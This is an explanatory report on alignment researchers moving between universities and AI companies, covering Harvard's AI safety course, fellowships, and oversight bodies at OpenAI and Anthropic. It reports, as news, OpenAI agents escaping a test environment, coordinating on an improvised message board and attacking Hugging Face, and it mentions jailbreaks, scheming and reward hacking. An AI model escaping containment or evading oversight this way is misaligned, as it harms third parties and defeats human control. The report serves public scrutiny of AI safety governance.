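After 2022, Bowman kept advising research at NYU but took no new students. An American doctorate in computer science takes five or six years, so a professor who admits nobody from 2023 on will have almost no students left by 2028, even if he keeps advising all his current ones. A short leave does much less damage. Aaronson, for example, came back after two years and started recruiting.

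Grosse and Barak remained professors, and the Vector Institute lists alignment first among Grosse's research interests. It is unclear how many students Dragan has taken on at Berkeley since joining Google DeepMind.

Before ChatGPT, the big company labs often let established professors stay at their universities part-time so they could continue training graduate students. Fortune (2025) found professors divided over whether this had changed. Some saw no difference, but one at NYU thought competition for talent had made these arrangements rarer.

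### Barak's course at Harvard

Barak taught more about safety after he joined OpenAI than before. In April 2023 he gave one three-hour lecture on it in a course on the foundations of deep learning, and wrote it up as *Thoughts on AI safety* (Windows on Theory, 2023). In autumn 2025 he taught a whole course on it, CS 2881R, which the head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, calls Harvard's first in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*.

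In *Call for suggestions* (2025), Barak asked LessWrong's readers what to include in his AI safety course. He wanted to cover nearly every way AI could go wrong, from malfunction and bias to arms races and loss of control, and to see what the field could learn from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control.

Students at Harvard and MIT could apply for the AI safety course, but they had to hand in a "Homework Zero" first, according to Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). The task was to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course. Half of those who took it were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, and perhaps a fifth of these,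 or about seven people, were doing doctorates.

Barak (2025), in *CS 2881R*, set out 13 weekly sessions:

| Date in 2025 | Topic | Guests listed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Introduction | – |
| 11 September | How developers train language models | – |
| 18 September | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and security | Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, Anthropic |
| 25 September | Model specifications | – |
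| 2 October | Content policies | Ziad Reslan, OpenAI |
| 9 October | Recursive self-improvement | – |
| 16 October | Capabilities and safety | – |
| 23 October | Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research; Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research |
| 30 October | Economic impacts | Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI |
| 6 November | Interpretability | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind; Jack Lindsey, Anthropic; Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, OpenAI |
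| 13 November | Emotional reliance and persuasion | – |
| 20 November | Military and surveillance uses | – |
| 4 December | Possible futures, student projects | – |

Nearly every week, a group of about four students presented a small experiment on that week's topic. For the first session, Barak proposed testing the reverse of emergent misalignment by training a model on the answers of another model with a good character and checking whether it behaved better on unrelated questions. For the second, an algorithm would search 10,000 famous names for the one that produced the best test scores when a prompt began with "You are X". In the week on security, one team would attack models with many-shot jailbreaking, the method Grosse's student Cem Anil had worked on at Anthropic, while another measured whether longer reasoning helped the models resist.

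Three weeks in, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that he had feared the groups would have no time to achieve anything, but was pleasantly surprised. He liked hearing about failed attempts, because researchers mostly present only the finished product. He also enjoyed getting out of the "SF bubble" and teaching a class that included engineers and law students. But he ran over time, worried that the lectures were too philosophical for students to learn much by doing, and admitted that a "tasting menu" course can't cover anything in depth.

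For the graded work, students first reproduced one of five published results with a small variation. They then wrote a paper of five to ten pages in the style of NeurIPS and presented a poster, usually in groups of two to four. There were about 23 of these projects. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 for each, though most groups spent much less.

That figure is useful because lack of computing power is the usual explanation for why safety research has to happen at a company. The students weren't studying the internals of frontier models, but two groups worked on identifying an unknown model with as few questions as possible, which requires only the access any customer has.

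Rinberg writes that a lot of safety papers have the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked". He thinks academics are most useful for finding out when the method stops working and what the paper left out.

### What OpenAI added, and what it may have crowded out

Barak's job helped attract students to the class. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, a student who helped run Harvard's AI safety student group, said he took the class partly because Barak was an industry expert. The job also brought in speakers. Of the ten guests on the syllabus, eight worked at one of the three frontier companies, four of them at OpenAI, and none was listed with a university affiliation. In the comments on his LessWrong post, Barak named an eleventh guest, Joel Becker of the evaluation group METR.

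Barak raised the conflict of interest himself, on the syllabus and on LessWrong. He said that he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily, and that he knew which of them would suit a given lecture. He invited students to complain to him, the staff or the school's administration, and said he would count it as a success if they went to work in safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

The topics do look like the choices of someone who works at OpenAI. Two consecutive weeks covered model specifications and content policies, the rules a company writes for its model's behaviour. Deliberative alignment starts from these rules, and Barak's paper with colleagues on that method was required reading in the second week. Corrigibility and debate, the two problems that academics had done most to take over from the forums, had no sessions of their own.

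In the session on specifications, the students wrote their own, and Barak said that some of the discussion might inform his thinking about changes to OpenAI's actual specification. The students could therefore have a small influence on how ChatGPT behaves, an opportunity very few university courses can offer.

Barak's course gave a week each to scheming and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems), worries that people discussed on the forums long before companies took them up. People from two independent research groups taught the week on scheming, and its reading list included papers by Hadfield-Menell and Krueger. One reader of Rinberg's post feared that a course so close to OpenAI would dismiss the dangers of recursive self-improvement, which the company openly states as an aim. The week on the subject partly answers that concern, though the lecture may not have been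 critical.

Students made a related complaint in an anonymous survey, which 21 of 69 answered and Rinberg had ChatGPT summarise. Respondents had a fairly strong wish for more time to question the guests and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. The session on economic impacts, where OpenAI's chief economist taught students how products like OpenAI's affect jobs, was the most open to this objection. A few respondents also thought that recording nearly every session made people less candid.

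Students gave the course an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). Students who did a hard homework assignment to get into an optional course may be more likely to enjoy it.

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026, as "AI Alignment and Safety". The students' notes are in Windows on Theory's *ML Theory seminar*. Carlini returned to speak on cyberattacks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, spoke on recursive self-improvement. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, covered reward hacking. Two Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, replaced OpenAI's as speakers on the economics of AI. So at least in the early lectures, the guests had weaker ties to OpenAI, Barak's employer, than the first year's guests did.

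Barak explained in *CS 2881* (2025), on Windows on Theory, that he sent his 2025 course posts to LessWrong because many people interested in AI safety go there. LessWrong gave the course its own page, *CS 2881r* (2025), and students published 11 posts there that a future employer might see.

### Teaching alignment at Toronto

*About This Course* describes a graduate course on alignment from winter 2024. It was probably Grosse's course at Toronto, although the description names neither him nor the university. The instructor believed it was the fifth time anyone had taught the subject as a regular course at a major university. All but one of the other courses had started in the previous six months.

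The course addressed the problem that had kept academics away, which was that many of the founding ideas were "scattered across the Internet" in forms that newcomers could not easily absorb or judge. Students presented and discussed papers on topics that had good ones, such as interpretability. For other topics, the instructor had to organise the material so that a machine learning student could follow it, and then lectured on it.

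About half the term covered idealised models of very powerful AI, such as perfect planners and universal induction, a theoretical way of predicting anything that follows a computable rule. Nobody can build such systems, but one can often prove how they would behave, then change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had analysed the off switch this way. The other half covered language models, including scalable oversight.

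If this was Grosse's course, a professor working with Anthropic devoted far more of it to the forums' theory than Barak, a theorist, did in his Harvard course a year and a half later. So working at a frontier company can't by itself explain what Barak left out. Models had also improved a great deal between the two courses, so there was more to say about real ones.

Students no longer depend on either man for an alignment course. Henderson (2025) offered an advanced seminar on safety and alignment at Princeton, *COS 598A*. Brown teaches one with a research project at the University of Utah, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* begins with why an AI would disobey and why its operator couldn't just shut it down, as the corrigibility literature did. In response to Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) said it might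 be able to help other universities with the administrative costs of copying the Harvard course.

### Fellowships

A course can give students a first project, but to become researchers they need a mentor who will read their drafts and point out mistakes for months. For a growing number of people, that mentor is a company employee they meet through a fellowship.

MATS pairs its fellows with mentors for about three months of full-time research, and some fellows stay longer. Bowman, who turned away new doctoral students at NYU, and Grosse are both MATS mentors. MATS lists Bowman's subjects as control, scheming and deception, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned to study them. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers similar mentoring from the company's own researchers for several months at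 a time.

Grosse's fellows work on influence functions and similar methods, or use them to study topics such as emergent misalignment. MATS says he spends one to two hours a week one-on-one with each of them. He has "shovel-ready" projects prepared, and lets exceptional fellows pursue their own ideas.

The weekly hours of supervision match what many doctoral students get, but they total only 12 to 24 hours over 12 weeks. A doctoral student who sees a supervisor for one hour a week, 40 weeks a year, for five years gets 200 hours.

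Grosse also asks for people who can already work independently for weeks at a time, reading the literature, designing and running an experiment, and interpreting the results. They need strong statistics or applied mathematics, preferably numerical linear algebra. These requirements roughly describe someone midway through a doctorate. A fellowship of this kind can move a trained researcher into alignment very quickly, but it relies on universities for most of the training.

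The timetable also makes peer review harder. Grosse's refereed papers usually reached a conference about six months after the first preprint. A fellow who started and finished within three months would therefore have to see the paper through review afterwards, probably while doing another job, whereas a doctoral student has time to resubmit after a rejection or two.

However, a five-year doctorate is awkwardly long for research on language models. A student who chose a thesis topic in autumn 2022 chose it before ChatGPT was released. A fellow can start on a problem that somebody noticed last month, and one who turns out to dislike alignment has spent only a summer on it. Fellowships also suit people who would never apply for a doctorate, such as mid-career engineers.

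Doctoral students and fellows are hardest to compare on independence. Doctoral students often start on their supervisor's idea, but they have years to move away from it, and their degree doesn't depend on whether staff at Anthropic like the result. A fellow whose mentor may soon be hiring has a reason to avoid offending that mentor.

The Anthropic Fellows Program produced the discovery of subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's hidden traits, such as a liking for owls, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The finding is a concern for any company that trains models on the output of other models. Four of Barak's students then studied how the effect works in a university class, according to Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025). This division of labour between fellowships and universities is sensible as long as universities have enough people to do the follow-up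 research.

### Who supervised doctorates, and who paid

In 2026, students could still find professors to supervise an alignment doctorate, including some of those who had moved. Aaronson had a group in Texas, Duvenaud was back in Toronto with Grosse, He He and Mengye Ren were running the group Bowman had founded at NYU, and Krueger was in Montreal. Some supervisors, including Shi Feng and Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, had worked on alignment as students or postdocs.

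Their money came from philanthropies, governments and companies, in very unequal amounts. Aaronson's philanthropic grant was 66 times what Microsoft gave the NYU group. Government money is less visible because it often funds people or machine learning in general, as with the National Science Foundation's grants and Grosse's Canada CIFAR chair.

Open Philanthropy has repeatedly supported academic alignment research, at Berkeley, at NYU and in Texas. But a field that relies this much on one foundation would be in trouble if the foundation lost interest. Doctoral students need funding for longer than most foundations stay interested in a topic.

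### Do students suffer when professors leave?

The best-known study of how professors' departures affect students covers 2004 to 2018, before the moves covered here. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities in that period, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found startups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Gofman and Jin found that students at the universities that lost them went on to start fewer AI companies, which is evidence that professors pass on something a replacement can't immediately supply. The finding isn't evidence about alignment, because hardly any of the 211 can have been teaching it.

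Newer research looks mostly at the people who move. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. A Chicago summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, reports that after a permanent move to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out 530% more patents than people who changed jobs within academia. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimated that moves to top firms reduced public research by about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. They also found that publishing at a leading AI conference raised a researcher's chance of such a move by 2 to 6 percentage points.

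Neither result fits the alignment professors very well. Grosse published more refereed alignment papers, and Bowman and Aaronson were officially on leave, not permanently gone. The averages better describe what happens to students, who usually have no professorship to keep.

爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI is speeding up science and hollowing out universities", 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that about 41% of new AI PhD graduates went to industry and 42% to academia in 2011. By 2022, the figures were 71% and 20%. Most of that shift came before any of the nine professors took a safety post. The article also reports findings by Akcigit and colleagues that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely as older ones to leave a university, and that about 70% of those who moved to a company were still in industry five years later. An assistant professor who leaves at 35 could have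 trained doctoral students for some 30 more years, far longer than a 60-year-old could.

### The argument in 2026

By summer 2026, the departures included people who had run academic departments and research centres. Jelani Nelson, who had chaired electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, took leave to join Anthropic's pretraining team, according to Wu's (2026) essay on why so many eminent people were joining AI companies, *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*. Tino Cuéllar left Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences to lead policy at Anthropic. Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the chair of the center's board, who said the news was "a surprise to all of us", given how short a time Cuéllar had been director.

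Neither took a job in alignment research. But a department chair helps decide who is hired and who teaches what, so losing one can affect students who never met that person. Kolter, by contrast, has run his department at Carnegie Mellon throughout his time on OpenAI's board.

Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing faculty to AI companies, which can offer computing power, data and the prospect of shares. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) names Chad Jones as one of two professors at the school who would be away this year. Jones was also one of two economists who spoke to Barak's class that October.

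Chandar and Frazier (2026), two academics who stayed, made a broader case in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. They argued that knowledge of the most advanced AI was collecting in a "Silicon Tower", where people use models months before the public can, and that society risked losing the expertise to govern what the companies build. This is the most serious of the complaints for alignment, because a university where no one understands the newest models can't check claims about their safety.

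Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expected most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to Zhang's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. He said that after having a company's resources, it would be very hard to go back to doing research with graduate students on very limited equipment. In the cycle he described as healthy, professors go into industry, learn things they could not have learned on campus, and return to teach them. His dean, Jennifer Chayes, worried that losing professors to companies would weaken Western open-source AI against China's.

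The outcome was slightly better among the alignment professors, since Aaronson and Duvenaud returned to academia. Gonzalez's reasoning predicts which of them would return. Aaronson could do his work with a whiteboard, and Duvenaud came back to write about economies and states. Bowman, who is still away, tests unreleased models, which no university has.

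## What authority did they have inside the companies, and how freely could they criticise?

Someone who tests an unreleased model can report that it is dangerous, but usually somebody else decides whether to release it. OpenAI moved Madry off his safety team within a year, and it never deployed Aaronson's watermark. Kolter is in a stronger position. He stayed at Carnegie Mellon, where he runs a department. Two American states also agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that his committee had power over releases.

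### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee as an advisory body in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the company and Leike had accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI said at the time that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to oversee the launch of his own company's products. Fortune (2024) pointed out that this might attract scrutiny.

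Kolter joined in August and became chair of the committee in September, when Altman left it. In *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) interpreted the change as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay investors but also has a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The committee belongs to the Foundation, so it is formally outside the company it oversees.

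| Date | Members | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman | Recommendations to the board only |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Paul Nakasone | Can delay a release until OpenAI deals with safety concerns |
| October 2025 | Kolter (chair) and three other directors | Can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
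| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins, Kolter still chair | Same |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes the committee's powers in the most detail. They cover developing models as well as releasing them. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

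According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives regular technical reports, including on how models behave after release. The 2025 agreements also let Kolter attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and give him the information directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety.

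These rights are broad, but they depend on what managers choose to report. Kolter's right to see what the directors see won't help him find a problem that managers haven't told the directors about.

### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

When the Associated Press asked Kolter this in autumn 2025, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes him as saying the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He thought the new agreements largely confirmed powers it already had.

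Six months later, in May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company and Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, which had also held up a model, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners from two nonprofits, quotes the transcript, and Lopatto and Field reported the formal delays in The Verge.

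So the committee has used its power, but the quoted testimony doesn't specify which models were delayed, why, or for how long. Two formal requests in about 20 months could mean that the committee rarely found a serious problem, or that OpenAI usually fixed problems once the committee asked about them.

In both the interview and the courtroom, Kolter talked about requesting delays, although the agreements let the committee require them. That may just be politeness between colleagues, and a chief executive who knows that the committee can insist has good reason to agree to a request. But OpenAI is not publicly known to have refused one, so it is hard to know how the committee would do if the company resisted delaying a finished model when a competitor was about to launch.

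### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious safety failure of Kolter's time as chair involved unreleased OpenAI models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

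Halting a release would not have helped here. The committee's broader authority over development might have, since restarting the evaluations on 7 July looks like the sort of decision it covers. But it isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any say in the restart. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation. The contract that defines the committee's approval right is also unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need its consent.

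The campaigners' other main complaint was about staffing. The members are part-time, and there was no public sign that anyone worked for them full-time on overseeing the company. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode had raised the issue in the same Associated Press story, saying he was "cautiously optimistic" if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later, he co-wrote the critical report.

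Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. They can give the committee a lot of information, but they work for the company, and their managers can reassign them. The committee would need at least a few staff of its own to check what those managers report. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but this is still an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop a launch.

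### Changes to the safety teams

OpenAI was reorganising those 200 people in the same summer. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving in July and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in under two years.

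The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Madry had led the team in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin first repeated the newspaper's report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's denial. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

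Both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether what remains is still a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but one manager is a weak substitute for a group whose whole job was to look at catastrophic risks together.

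Putting safety under research can be justified, because many safety problems come from training and the people who run the training have to fix them. But it also makes one executive responsible both for making the models more capable and for the people who may want to slow that down. An outside committee is more important under this arrangement.

Not For Private Gain also found that the policy Madry's team had begun, now called the Preparedness Framework, was out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had last updated it in April 2025. The policy was supposed to specify safeguards before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. By August 2026, OpenAI thought its new model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and the safeguards were still missing. The company then said it would update the policy and slow some training in the meantime.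 Improvised safeguards may be good, but the purpose of writing them early was to avoid deciding under pressure.

### Was Kolter the right person?

When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment in 2024, one forum user looked into his record and found no statements or research by him on extreme risks, though the user had heard good things about his views on adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick). Kolter had also not signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

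This was a fair description of what Kolter had published, though not signing a statement is weak evidence of what someone believes. In his 2025 interview he listed bioweapons, cyberattacks and chatbots' effects on mental health among the committee's concerns. He also said that very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated "the explosion of risks that are emerging right now". Some of the forum writers had been predicting similar risks for 20 years, which is presumably why the user wanted one of them on the board.

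Kolter's expertise covers only some of the risks. He knows how an attacker gets a model to misbehave, but the Hugging Face agents misbehaved without an attacker, which is the kind of failure the forum writers had mostly worried about.

Kolter says on his home page that he co-founded Gray Swan and advises it. Co-founders normally own shares. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder, chose to divest.

Gray Swan sells AI security, so a committee that demands more security testing could bring it more business. If OpenAI or one of its competitors bought from Gray Swan, Kolter would have an interest in a company he oversees or in one of its rivals. Universities generally require professors to report such interests to the university, but not to the public. None of this is evidence that he has favoured Gray Swan, and people who know how to break models nearly always have ties to companies that need that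 skill.

Other directors have closer business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company in July 2026, each run a business that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. At that time, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who wasn't also on the company's board.

### Christiano joins the committee

The states had foreseen this overlap between the boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a promise that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 seems to have met that condition weeks before the deadline.

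Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the safety committee, and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is not a professor, but he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has experience with the risks that the forum user couldn't find in Kolter's record. He also advises the US government on frontier models. The Foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest but leaves the government without an experienced evaluator.

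In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the day he joined, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He argued that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they do, and that automated AI research could make such agents far more capable within months. He wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

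He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Even so, new directors rarely announce that the company is not on course to avoid a catastrophe, and OpenAI appointed him anyway. He also said that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify, but outsiders currently can't verify most of the committee's work.

Kolter was much quieter. He had not publicly commented on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his position, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技. A chair overseeing an investigation has good reason not to comment on it, but that silence leaves the public with little information beyond the company's own account.

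### A comparable seat at Anthropic

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Kolter's committee is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In July 2026 the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve who spent more than two decades as an academic economist. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

The trust's main power is choosing directors. It elects four of Anthropic's seven, although one of those seats was vacant in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The trustees also advise the company's leaders on risks, but that is different from the written right to halt a particular release, which Kolter's committee has at OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit board as a whole appoints the company's directors. Trustees who disliked how Anthropic handled a launch could replace directors, which is a stronger power than delaying one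 model but probably too slow to stop the launch.

Anthropic (2026) says its trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no shares in the company. As with OpenAI's committee, an important document is secret, here the trust agreement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's planned public offering to put increasing pressure on the arrangement.

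Stubbs's conflict of interest is mostly at Harvard. Until weeks before the appointment, he was the senior adviser on generative AI to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and in that role he helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude. He remains a professor and a member of the faculty's committee on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He holds no Anthropic shares, so he has no obvious financial reason to favour Claude. It would still be sensible for him to sit out that committee's discussions of which company's models Harvard should use.

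### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang helped run the safety cases programme. A week later, the three wrote a letter to Kolter's committee and two other groups, which they also made public in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

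They denied leaking a story about a technique that makes models harder to monitor, and described the rest of the dispute as follows:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's rules on dealing with METR as they stood, but the company was still writing those rules during the investigation.
- Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He had discussed it with board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared.
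- Wang still had access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They asked OpenAI to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders under clear rules, and to keep its promise to put outside auditors inside the company. They mainly feared that colleagues would now keep quiet.

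OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it didn't link to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But Korbak says the company told him in person that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that he had nothing in writing.

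Outsiders can't settle this. Wang's account is the easiest to check because a request to the IT department leaves a record, but OpenAI holds that record. Some of the three may have broken a rule, and the dismissals may still have frightened everyone else. If the rules were changing during the investigation, a careful employee might reasonably decide to tell METR less next time, which would be bad for safety whoever is right about Korbak.

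The committee is unusually well placed to find out, because it doesn't report to the managers who dismissed them and has a claim to see safety information. The unpublished contract might also clarify whether the committee's authority extends to the treatment of safety staff. ABC News quotes a reply from the company but none from the committee.

### What insiders could say in public

None of the three was a professor, but professors at these companies can face similar limits. A confidentiality agreement stops people from revealing a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising it, even over publicly known facts. Aaronson signed a non-disclosure agreement when he joined OpenAI, but he had already ruled out any post that would require him to censor himself or promise not to disparage the company.

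He kept some of that freedom in practice. He said OpenAI never used his watermark because it feared losing customers, an unflattering explanation that he could give without revealing how any model worked.

Barak publicly reviews rival companies' policies while working at OpenAI. His reviews can be useful because he knows what to look for, but criticising a competitor is a poor test of how freely he can speak. Whether someone can publish bad news about their own company is a better test.

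The professors can clearly criticise their own companies' models, as Barak's post on confessions and Bowman's alignment assessments of Claude have shown. This candour also suits the companies, because it shows that they are looking for problems.

Bad news about managers' decisions comes out less easily. The public learned about the committee's two formal delays because Musk sued, and about the restart on 7 July because OpenAI published details after the attack. A professor inside the company might know much more about such decisions, but explaining them would usually mean revealing internal discussions that confidentiality agreements are meant to protect.

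Softer pressures can also discourage criticism. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 to help design Claude's character, and wrote about whether people worried about AI safety should work at such companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Most people write a little more carefully when they know that their new employer's press office will read the draft, though the staff may not have changed anything in his.

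Still, 394 people at OpenAI signed the open letter on pacing AI development that Tsimerman welcomed, according to Korbak and colleagues. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and the letter was addressed to the government, so signers didn't have to accuse their own managers of anything.

Researchers can also criticise a company by resigning. According to CNMO科技, a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development. Resigning should be easier for a tenured professor on leave, such as Bowman, but he would lose access to unreleased models, and confidentiality agreements usually still apply after someone leaves.

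Critics outside the companies can write freely but often lack information. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the two states and could mark eight of them only as "presumed compliant". One of the eight was Kolter's right to attend company board meetings, and the critics had no way of knowing whether he had attended.

An outside evaluator with inside access might avoid both problems. METR had already published its own report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company, under rules covering conflicts of interest, talks with employees and publication. This was close to what the dismissed researchers had first asked for. But Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, and Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces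 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appears much more restrictive.
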